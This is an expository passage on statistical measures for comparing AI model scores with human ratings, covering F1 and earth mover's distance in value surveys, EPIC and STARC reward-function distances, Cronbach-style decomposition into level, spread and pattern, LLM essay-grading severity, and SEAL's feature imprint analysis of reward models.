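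*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) compared 112 people in seven countries with five language models. Each person said how far an AI assistant should uphold each of 56 values, such as "National Security" and "Creativity", in one of four settings: healthcare, education, collaborative writing or the public sector. Four people answered for each combination of country and setting. The models answered eight versions of each question. The researchers averaged the human and model answers separately, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and compared them in two ways.

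For the first measure, the alignment rate, they turned every average into "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an F1 score. They coded disagreement as 1, which F1 normally treats as the target, so the formula is

F1 = 2 × both disagree / (2 × both disagree + only the model disagrees + only people disagree).

Deepseek-r1 had the highest average across countries, at 0.529, and GPT-4o-mini the lowest, at 0.405. All five models scored lowest in India, where Deepseek-r1 reached 0.255, compared with 0.685 in Germany. *ValueCompass* describes the rates as moderate and the misalignments as alarming, citing National Security, which people often endorsed and the models largely rejected.

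The F1 formula here leaves out the values that both people and the model endorse, so a score of 0.529 does not mean that they agreed on 53% of values. Suppose both endorse 40 of the 56 values and both reject 6, while the model alone rejects 8 and people alone reject 2. They agree on 82% of values, but F1 is 12/22, or 0.55. If the researchers had coded endorsement as 1 instead of rejection, the same answers would give an F1 of 80/90, or 0.89.

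Turning answers into yes or no also discards their strength. If people average 0.52 on a value and the model averages 0.48, they count as disagreeing despite a gap of only 0.04, while averages of 0.52 and 1.00 count as agreement despite a gap of 0.48. A longer preprint of *ValueCompass* (2024) gives this loss of information as the reason for the second measure, the L1 distance. For Deepseek-r1, most distances in Germany were below 0.1, while many in India were above it.

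A distance of 0.1 is only 0.4 points on the original five-point scale. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of four people typically misses their country's average by about 0.4 points, so even a model that matched the country perfectly would show distances of around 0.1 from sampling error alone. The large gaps, such as the one on National Security, are better evidence of a real difference.

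### The earth mover's distance

The earth mover's distance (EMD) compares whole distributions of answers, so a divided public no longer looks like a neutral one. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers costs that share times the number of options it moves. For N options in order, it is

EMD = |P_1 − Q_1| + |P_2 − Q_2| + … + |P_(N−1) − Q_(N−1)|,

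where P_k is the model's probability of choosing option k or a lower one and Q_k is the share of people who did. Say that half of people choose option 1 out of 4 and half choose option 4, while the model splits its probability between options 2 and 3. Both averages are 2.5, so the mean signed gap is zero. The EMD is 1, because every answer has to move one step.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, used the EMD to compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey on 206 questions. They converted it into an alignment score:

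alignment = 1 − EMD / (N − 1).

The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when everyone chooses one end of the scale and the model puts all its probability on the other. The divided public above gives 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Scores tend to look high. Even a model that gives every option the same probability scores at least 0.5. If people split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across four options, that model scores 0.83 without any information about them. Readers therefore need the score of such a baseline for comparison.

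The score also depends on how researchers obtain the model's distribution. Shen, Singh and colleagues used the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the full answer, and counts from ten written replies. Rewording the prompt or relabelling the options shifted all three. With some models, including a leading space when reading the probability of "A", rather than omitting it, changed the top answer on more than half of the questions. Telling a model which country to represent moved its answers closer to that country's in nearly every case, though the written replies of some larger models hardly changed. The probed values correlated weakly with how models rated actions in everyday scenarios, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

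Because the EMD compares distributions, it ignores which response received which score. In the running example, the raters and Model B both gave one 3, one 4, one 5 and one 6, so the EMD between their pooled scores is zero. To avoid this, researchers must calculate the EMD separately for each question or response and average the results.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Subtracting one score from another only makes sense if a point on the scale means the same thing for people and models, and a shared questionnaire doesn't guarantee this. *ValueCompass* describes a five-point scale for both, but the sample prompt in its appendix gives models four options, with no neutral one. When both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, "agree" is 0.75 on the five-point scale and 0.67 on the four-point scale. If the models did answer on four points, a person and a model who both agreed would be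 0.08 apart, nearly as much as the typical distance in Germany.

Language models can use the same rating scale differently. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), several models rated how strongly texts supported or opposed a given value, from −10 to 10. The highest and lowest ratings of the same text were 7.1 points apart on average, and for 48% of texts the models disagreed about whether the text supported the value. The researchers then had the models compare texts, and used the Plackett-Luce model to convert the comparisons into scores on the same range. The average spread fell to 2.8 points, and the share of texts they disagreed about fell to 29%. Part of this improvement may come from the rescaling, which makes every set of scores fill the same range. But the new scores also ordered 84.2% of pairs as human annotators did, compared with 77.4% for direct ratings.

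Reward scores are even harder to use in a gap score because, besides having an arbitrary zero, they have no unit that corresponds to a rating point. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The scores differed strikingly in scale and range between models.

One remedy is standardising, which subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues used only the division, dividing score differences within pairs by the standard deviation of each model's rewards. Another is to replace scores with ranks. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* used Kendall's tau for this. Ranking also removes differences in skew, which standardising leaves in place. The third is a fitted link, a function estimated from data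 that converts a model's score into a predicted rating. The simplest link is a straight line, while ordinal regression allows for unequal steps between ratings.

The next table applies each remedy to the running example and then takes the mean absolute gap.

| | Original scores | Standardised | Ranks | Straight-line link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
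| Model C | 1.0 | undefined | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three remedies erase Model A's gap. Standardising subtracts 4.5 from the raters' scores and 5.5 from A's, so the extra point disappears. This loses nothing for a reward model, whose average score is arbitrary, but it hides a real error in a model that rates on the raters' own scale. A developer who publishes every response with a score of at least 5 would publish two responses using the raters' scores and three using Model A's.

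Standardising also changes the unit of the gap to standard deviations. Model B's gap is 0.89 standard deviations, and the same errors would give a larger gap in a set of responses that varied less in quality. Model C's scores have a standard deviation of zero, so standardising them would mean dividing by zero.

If both sets of scores vary, the mean squared gap between them after standardising is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. For Model B, r is 0.6, so the gap is 0.8. The standardised gap therefore gives the same information as the correlation, and none about the scores' level or spread.

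### EPIC and STARC: distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible, have built distances between reward functions that ignore scale. A reward function gives a number to each step from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. The agent adds up these rewards over time, multiplying each one by a discount γ, usually just below 1, once for every step of delay.

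Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) showed in *STARC* that subtracting one reward function from another can mislead in both directions. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a large gap from the original function but leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged. Dividing every reward by 1,000 produces a function that differs very little from the same function with its signs reversed, although the two favour opposite behaviour.

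Potential shaping also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It assigns a potential Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with high potential and loses it on leaving.

The distance that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed ignores both changes. They named it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it takes three steps:

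1. Remove any shaping from both reward functions by replacing R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where the average is over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of steps.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

If shaping takes 5 off the reward for every move out of a state, the average reward for leaving that state also falls by 5, so subtracting this average in the first step cancels the change. The correlation is then unaffected by any remaining differences in zero point and unit. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

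For a reward model that scores a complete response in a single step, removing shaping means subtracting the average score for each prompt, which also removes the prompt's arbitrary constant. The calculation is even simpler when the reward depends only on the state reached, as in the tasks in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), because the distance can be computed directly from the correlation between the original rewards. In the running example, the EPIC distance from the raters is 0 for Model A, 0.45 for Model B and undefined for Model C.

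STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances computed in a similar order. It removes shaping, divides by a measure of the rewards' overall size, then measures the distance. The first step also removes changes that move reward between possible next states without altering an action's expected reward. If nothing is left after this step, STARC leaves the reward at zero instead of dividing, so Model C gets a distance. With Euclidean length as the measure of both size and distance, the distance is 0 for A, 0.89 for B and 1 for C, and would be 2 for a complete reversal.

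Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, which is the true reward an agent can lose by following the other reward function. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates from samples are less exact. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimate for a random reward was 1.38. The paper attributes the inflation to absolute values, which turn all noise into positive distance. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order.

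EPIC distance also depends on which steps are sampled. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a rarely visited spot, where it gave a larger reward than the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random steps, but 0.397 when the sample mixed random steps with an expert's. Agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) adds that EPIC becomes unreliable when the data cover few of the possible steps. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares will see fewer than 400.

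EPIC and STARC both need a reference reward function. Simulated tasks often come with one, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for datasets that include true rewards. Human raters supply only noisy ratings or choices on some responses, so researchers must first estimate a human reward function, usually by training a reward model on those judgements. The score is then the distance between the model being evaluated and a second model that approximates the raters' preferences.

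Gleave and colleagues suggested training such a stand-in on a large human dataset. If the stand-in is at most 0.1 from the true human reward, and a new model is 0.2 from the stand-in, the new model must be between 0.1 and 0.3 from the true reward. But nobody can calculate the 0.1 without the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also suggested that models trained in different ways are more likely to be right when they end up close together. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found that reward models seem to inherit biases from the language models they are built on. Closeness is therefore weaker evidence when two models share a starting point, because both could be far from the raters.

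Even a known reference reward can be a poor substitute for human judgement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the EPIC distance between rewards that language models had written for simulated robots and the tasks' reference rewards. The distances averaged 0.2 to 0.3 on one set of tasks and 0.3 to 0.45 on another, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for random rewards. Yet they did not predict the trained robots' benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08. Gleave and colleagues had found that smaller distances went with better results, but the distances for their learned rewards ranged from 0.04 to 0.78, which made good and bad rewards easier to tell apart.

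The study also tested walking and crawling tasks for humanoid robots. Nine of the 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters, both study authors, judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

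## Splitting a gap into level, spread and pattern

Models A and B both have a mean squared gap of 1.0, but A scores every response a point too high, while B puts neighbouring responses in the wrong order. Algebra can separate these errors by splitting the mean squared gap into three parts that add up to the total.

### The three-part identity

Let m̄ and h̄ be the average scores of the model and the raters, s_m and s_h the standard deviations of their scores (dividing by n), and r the correlation between the two sets. Each gap is the difference between the averages plus a remainder:

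m_i − h_i = (m̄ − h̄) + [(m_i − m̄) − (h_i − h̄)].

The remainders average zero, so squaring both sides and averaging leaves no cross term:

mean squared gap = (m̄ − h̄)² + s_m² + s_h² − 2 × r × s_m × s_h.

Subtracting 2 × s_m × s_h and adding it back gives the three parts:

mean squared gap = (m̄ − h̄)² + (s_m − s_h)² + 2 × s_m × s_h × (1 − r).

The first term measures the difference in level, the second the difference in spread, and the third the difference in pattern. In the running example, the raters' scores have an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12.

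| | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with raters | Level | Spread | Pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.5 | 1.12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 4.5 | 1.12 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 4.5 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Subtracting 1 from all of Model A's scores makes them match the raters' exactly. If a model orders responses correctly but exaggerates the differences between them, a developer can multiply each score's distance from the average by a constant below 1. Rescaling can't correct the order of Model B's scores. Correcting it takes better training data or clearer instructions, and usually an analysis of which features of the responses cause the errors. Model C's gap is entirely in spread, but it also needs new information because its scores are all the same and rescaling can't separate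 them.

The parts are not fully independent, because the pattern term contains both standard deviations. If Model B moved all its scores 40% closer to 4.5, its spread gap would rise from 0 to 0.2, but its pattern gap would fall from 1 to 0.6. The total would fall from 1 to 0.8, even though its scores would stay in the same wrong order.

### Cronbach's components of accuracy

Psychologists worked on this problem in the 1950s while comparing personality profiles. In *Assessing similarity between profiles*, Cronbach and Gleser (1953) presented a distance based on the sum of squared differences between two profiles, and warned that reducing a profile to an index loses information. They called a profile's level, spread and pattern its elevation, scatter and shape. Their scatter is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of scores, according to the workshop notes *Person-Target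 Profiling* (2003).

Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, applied similar algebra to people's accuracy in judging others. In studies of the time, a judge filled in a questionnaire as they thought another person would, and researchers used the size of the errors to measure empathy. Cronbach split the squared error into four components. The last column of the table shows the equivalent of each for a model that predicts how each rater will score each response.

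| Component | What the judge has to know | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The average answer overall | How high raters score in general |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers | Which raters are generous |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which items get higher answers | Which responses are popular |
| Differential accuracy | Who answers an item unusually high or low for them | Which rater likes which response |

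Suppose one rater scores two responses 3 and 5, another scores them 7 and 5, and the model predicts 5 every time. The mean squared gap is 2. Half of it is differential elevation, because the second rater gives higher scores on average, and half is differential accuracy, because the two raters prefer different responses. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score whoever the rater is, so it cannot reduce either half.

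Cronbach used a study by Chowdhry and Newcomb to show how a combined score could mislead. The study found that group leaders estimated what share of the group agreed with various statements more accurately than other members did. The leaders may have had more insight into the group's opinions, or they may simply have used the right part of the percentage scale more often. Cronbach's one firm recommendation was to measure the components separately. A journal version followed in 1955. Together with similar critiques, it nearly halted research on accuracy in judging personality for some years.

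The last three components each split further into spread and correlation. From this split, Cronbach derived the rule that the best spread equals the correlation multiplied by the true standard deviation. Suppose pupils' IQs have a standard deviation of 16, and a teacher's estimates of them correlate at 0.40 with the true values. If the estimates vary as much as the true IQs, the mean squared error is 307. Giving every pupil the average would reduce it to 256, and estimates with a standard deviation of 6.4 would reduce it to 215. A model whose scores vary less than the raters' may therefore be making sensible use of weak information, but the narrower spread is still a fault if the model is meant to simulate the range of human ratings.

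A judge can also order the items well but exaggerate the differences between them. In a demonstration with eight people who had interviewed one another, one judge's predictions of the average answers correlated at 0.92 with the true averages, but their standard deviation was 0.76, compared with 0.44 for the true averages. This judge scored poorly on stereotype accuracy despite the high correlation.

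### Correlation, intraclass correlation and concordance

Agreement coefficients differ in which of the three parts they count. Pearson's correlation reflects only pattern. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in all the scores comes from differences between responses, as opposed to differences between the people or models scoring them. It has several versions. A consistency version ignores differences in level, while an absolute-agreement version penalises them. Lin's concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, counts all three parts:

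concordance = 1 − mean squared gap / [s_m² + s_h² + (m̄ − h̄)²].

The denominator is the mean squared gap that the same averages and spreads would produce if the two sets of scores were uncorrelated.

| | Pearson | Intraclass, consistency | Intraclass, absolute agreement | Lin's concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Model C | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

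The last two columns would be nearly equal with many responses. An intraclass correlation is hard to interpret unless its version is stated, since Model A's could be 1 or 0.77 depending on the version. Concordance also depends on how much the responses vary. If the raters' scores and Model A's were spread twice as widely, the same extra point would give a concordance of 0.91. Because concordance combines level, spread and pattern into one number, a value of 0.6 does not show whether the remedy is a new scale or a new model.

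### Value priorities in 75 language models

A comparison of 75 language models with 376 American adults shows how much these coefficients can differ. People and models rated the importance of various qualities in an AI system from 0 to 10, and the researchers combined the ratings into six values, including agency, which concerns self-direction.

| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 |
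| Social Good | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive Capacity | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational Integration | 8.83 | 6.88 |
| Agency | 1.79 | 3.55 |

These two columns have a correlation of 0.98 but a concordance of 0.59. Their mean squared gap is 5.03, of which 2.59 is level, 2.27 is spread and 0.18 is pattern. The models gave higher ratings overall than people did and separated Agency from the other values much more sharply. The researchers concluded that most models reproduced the human ordering and that some exaggerated the differences.

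The averages support the point about exaggeration better than the point about ordering. Almost all of the 0.98 correlation comes from Agency, which both groups rated far below the other five values. Without Agency, the correlation between the two groups' averages is 0.04. People's highest-rated value, Adaptive Capacity, came fourth among the models. People's averages for these five values lie within 0.73 points of one another, so their order isn't very informative, but the 0.98 correlation still suggests much closer agreement than the table shows.

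Each model's score is calculated by subtracting the model's average from its ratings and the human average from the human ratings, then multiplying the correlation between the two sets by 1 / (1 + the root mean squared gap between them). Subtracting the averages deliberately removes differences in level, because the score is meant to compare relative priorities. In the lowest-scoring quarter of models, the average correlation was still 0.93, and most of the loss came from the second factor. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score, at 0.575, while GPT-5, released more than two years later, scored 0.296.

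The median person scored 0.317 against the average human profile, lower than 56 of the 75 models. Averaging explains much of this, because people's opposite priorities cancel out and leave the average profile flatter than most individual ones. A model with as much spread as a typical person would then appear to have too much, so the spread gap in the table probably overstates how much the models differ from individual people.

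### Severity in essay scoring

When language models grade essays, the level gap is called severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the most severe scored 189 points below it. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56 and did not reflect these differences in severity.

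The identity allows each model's error to be recalculated without its severity, by subtracting the squared average difference from the mean squared gap and taking the square root of the result. The last column below shows this recalculated error.

| Model | Average difference | Correlation | Root mean squared gap | Without level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
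| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error of all 12 models before the correction and the smallest after it. Level accounts for about 60% of its mean squared gap, compared with 3% for Llama. A school that picked a grader by raw error would reject Sonnet 4.6, even though it benefits most from a simple adjustment.

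Sunkavalli also tested such adjustments on held-out essays. Without correction, the root mean squared gap averaged 191 points across the models. Shifting each model's scores by a constant, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced it to 160. Adjusting the spread as well reduced it to 154, which left roughly two thirds of the original mean squared gap. Some of the remainder is noise in the human scores, which came from online correction services with no record of who graded each essay.

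The consequences are largest when a score decides an outcome. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, one of the most severe models, failed 56% of all essays where the human reference passed them. Shifting its scores cut this share to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% of all essays that the reference failed, so the two still disagreed on about a quarter of the essays. A correction can also go out of date when the model changes. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points on average, which would look like a sudden decline in students' writing.

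Human graders also differ in severity, but apparently much less when they have trained together. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. That comparison favours the humans, because the range among 11 models is naturally wider than the difference between two people. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the models' severity was still 8 to 15 times as variable as the raters'.

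### Bunched scores and the breadth ratio

Differences in spread often appear as central tendency, which means avoiding the ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied this with a dementia screening test in which patients draw a clock and clinicians score it from 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one point of the clinical score on 92% of 597 drawings, about the same as the best image model trained for the task (91%). But GPT-5 and the other language models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, did not remove the tendency.

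Part of this is unavoidable, because an error on a drawing that deserves a 0 can only raise the score. The same limit applied to the trained image models, but their scores were distributed much more like the clinicians'. The practical harm is less clear, because the study counted a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 would not alter the result.

Noise in human scores can also make a model's scores look more bunched than they are. An unusually high human score is often partly luck, so an independent grader will tend to score the same essay lower. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting essays by one human rater's scores and comparing the models with the other rater. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four English essay sets, but they did not on the third, and they exaggerated the differences on the fourth.

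Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured spread on latent scores instead of the ratings themselves. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, treats a rating as a noisy sign of an unobserved quality. In the version they used, the probability that a judge gives response j a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ_j − β_k))),

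where θ_j is the response's latent score, β_k is the threshold for that rating, and α measures how sharply the judge separates better responses from worse ones. For people and for each language model, the researchers took the median latent score of responses with the highest rating and subtracted the median of those with the lowest. The breadth ratio is the model's result divided by the people's.

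The ratio was above 1 in 136 of 140 comparisons, which covered seven models and 20 criteria for text and images. It was close to 1 for the coherence of assistant responses and reached 4.4 for the quality of edited images. Choi and colleagues interpret high ratios as a sign that models amplify differences in quality.

A high ratio can also occur when a model bunches its ratings near the middle of the scale. The statistical method puts every judge's latent scores on roughly the same scale, with a standard deviation near 1. Suppose people use all five ratings equally often, while a model orders the responses identically but gives only 5% of them a 1 and 5% a 5. The responses that the model rates 1 or 5 are then more unusual than those that people rate 1 or 5, and the ratio is about 1.5, even though the model's ratings vary less. Interpreting the breadth ratio therefore also requires a count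 of how often each rating occurs.

Choi and colleagues also checked whether the latent scores rose with the human ratings. For text they generally did, which suggests that the models judged the same quality as the raters but on a different scale, so rescaling could help. For some image criteria, the scores levelled off or fell as the human ratings rose, and the correlations between the two were near zero. Rescaling could not help with these criteria, on which the models may have judged something else.

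### Halo and relations between answers

Judges often give a response several sub-scores, such as for grammar, argument and structure. Even when each sub-score has the right level and spread, the judge's general impression may influence them all, which is known as a halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation remaining between an essay's sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity.

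When language models and trained people scored the same essays on the same criteria, the median model had less halo: 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters on one set, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on another. The first comparison had suggested the opposite, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on the method. The same human raters had values of only 0 to 0.26 when the analysis left out the language models. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request reduced halo in five of the six models tested, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

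Relations between scores can also reveal a judge's assumptions. Cronbach suggested that if someone consistently predicts that quiet people are also shy, this correlation is part of their "implicit theory of personality". A judge who predicts one trait perfectly but wrongly assumes that a second always accompanies it will make errors on the second.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, turned this kind of comparison into a metric for survey answers called the self-correlation distance. For every pair of questions, it compares how the two answers correlate across people with how they correlate across repeated conversations with a model, treating each conversation as one respondent. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of correlations.

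Comparing the correlations between answers detects differences that no question-by-question metric can. Suppose half of the public agrees with both of two statements and the other half disagrees with both. In each conversation, a model agrees with exactly one of the two, chosen at random. It also agrees with each statement half the time, so the earth mover's distance is zero for both statements. But the correlation between the two answers is 1 for the public and −1 for the model.

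Libovický asked four small language models 143 questions from the World Values Survey. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering had the lowest mean squared gap from American respondents of all the setups compared, at 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is similar to the gaps between Western countries. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between the human populations. Its answers to different questions were too strongly correlated with each other. A Llama model had a larger mean squared gap (0.059) but a smaller self-correlation distance (1.29).

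Sampling error may account for part of the excess. The human correlations came from at least 1,200 people per country, while Libovický recommends dozens of conversations per model. With 50 conversations, two unrelated answers would typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, compared with 0.03 for 1,200 people. Comparisons should therefore include a human sample of the same size as the sample of conversations.

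*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Shi and Haupt in which views on different questions were more strongly correlated among simulated philosophers than among real ones. Further training on preferences only partly corrected this.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses two measures to compare the correlations in people's and models' answers. The first measures whether the same pairs of questions tend to go together, and the second measures whether the correlations are equally strong. A model that exaggerates every correlation by the same factor would do well on the first and badly on the second.

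*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) applies this separation to training. One trained component estimates how often people give each answer, and a second estimates which answers the same person gives together. A final step then changes the second component's output as little as possible to match the first's frequencies. Across two surveys, this brought the relations between answers closer to those in people's responses without reducing accuracy on individual questions. New samples of real respondents still matched the surveys better.

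## Measures built on features and principles

Splitting a gap into level, spread and pattern can show that a model orders responses differently from the raters, but not which properties of the responses explain the difference. To find those properties, researchers label each response for features such as length, harmlessness or adherence to a principle like "reject cruelty", then estimate how each feature relates to the model's scores or the raters' choices. They usually have a language model do the labelling, since there can be hundreds of thousands of responses.

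### Feature imprint

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) introduced three measures of what a reward model learns from human choices: feature imprint, alignment resistance and alignment robustness. The study applied them to 160,800 pairs of assistant responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records which response in each pair a rater preferred. Some pairs concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. The study compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three datasets of answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF.

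GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI language model, first labelled all 321,600 responses for 19 features, mostly with a yes or no. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the goals of the training. Revel and colleagues called the other 17, such as eloquence and sentiment, spoiler features, because a reward model might pick them up by accident. They then fitted a regression to each model's scores:

r = a_i + β_1 × x_1 + β_2 × x_2 + … + error.

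Here r is the reward for a response in pair i, a_i is a constant for that pair, and each x is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is a feature imprint, which is how much the reward rises when a response has that feature and the other labels stay the same.

| Feature | Chosen responses with it | Rejected responses with it | Imprint, earlier model | Imprint, later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
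| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Human-like | 4.1% | 3.0% | −0.92 | −0.61 |

The largest change was in harmlessness. Converted to probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, the imprints give a harmless response a 30% chance of beating an otherwise identical harmful one under the earlier model and an 89% chance under the later model. The earlier model had probably learned to reward full answers, including answers to harmful requests. Eloquence had less influence in the later model, and violating someone's privacy, which had raised a response's score, now lowered it sharply.

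The constant for each pair removes each prompt's arbitrary zero point. It also means a pair provides information about a feature only if its two responses differ on that feature. Since GPT-4-turbo labelled about nine in ten responses harmless, at most 16% of the pairs can have differed on harmlessness.

SEAL regresses only the models' scores on the features, so an imprint does not show whether raters give the feature the same weight. The percentages in the table imply only that, when just one response in a pair was harmless, raters chose it between 64% and 100% of the time. The model's 89% could therefore be too high, too low or about right.

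An imprint holds the other features constant and the percentages do not, so the apparent disagreements in other rows do not establish that the later model contradicts the raters. Refusals were equally common among chosen and rejected responses but earned 0.61 extra points. Coherent and human-like responses were more common among the chosen ones but had negative imprints. Raters might prefer a refusal to an equally unhelpful answer but still choose refusals no more often overall, because they also value help and refusals are usually unhelpful. Checking this would require a second regression on the same features, with the raters' choices as the outcome. For yes-or-no choices, this would normally be a logistic regression. Its weights would not be directly comparable with reward points, because they also depend on how noisy the choices are.

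Revel and colleagues also measured how much training had changed the rewards for each pair of responses. They treated the two rewards as a vector and calculated the angle between the earlier and later models' vectors. This angle depends on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses change from (1, 2) to (2, 1), the angle is 37 degrees. Adding 10 to all four rewards doesn't change the predicted choices, but it reduces the angle to 5 degrees. Findings based on these angles, such as the claim that helpfulness has an effect only through rejected responses, are therefore hard to interpret.

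### Alignment resistance

Alignment resistance is 100% minus pairwise accuracy, or the share of pairs in which the reward model's preference differs from the rater's. Accuracy was 57% for the earlier model and 74% for the later one, so the later model's resistance was 26%. The next table splits the pairs by whether each model matched the rater.

| Earlier model → later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4-turbo agrees with the rater |
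|---|---|---|
| Match → match | 48% | 86% |
| Mismatch → match | 26% | 74% |
| Mismatch → mismatch | 18% | 34% |
| Match → mismatch | 8% | 47% |

The 26% consists of the 18% of pairs that stayed mismatched and the 8% that went from matched to mismatched. The paper's abstract applies this figure to pairs on which GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the raters, but its text and table count all pairs. Adding HH-RLHF to the training data corrected about three fifths of the earlier mismatches and created new ones in about one in seven of the pairs that had matched. Both models were scored on pairs that the later model had trained on, so its accuracy on new pairs could be lower.

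The last column compares the raters' choices with GPT-4-turbo's labels. Revel and colleagues counted GPT-4-turbo as preferring the more helpful response, or the more harmless one if both were equally helpful. The two responses had identical labels in 73% of pairs, so the column covers the remaining 27%. Where the reward model stayed mismatched, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the rater only 34% of the time. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'.

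Ordinary rater error would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a fifth of the recorded choices go against what most raters would choose, and the reward model and GPT-4-turbo each pick the majority's favourite 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The reward model would then contradict 26% of the recorded choices. GPT-4-turbo would agree with the rater on 35% of those pairs and on 88% of the others. The table's figures, weighted by group size, are 38% and 82%. A measured resistance of 26% can therefore arise from ordinary errors by the raters and the models.

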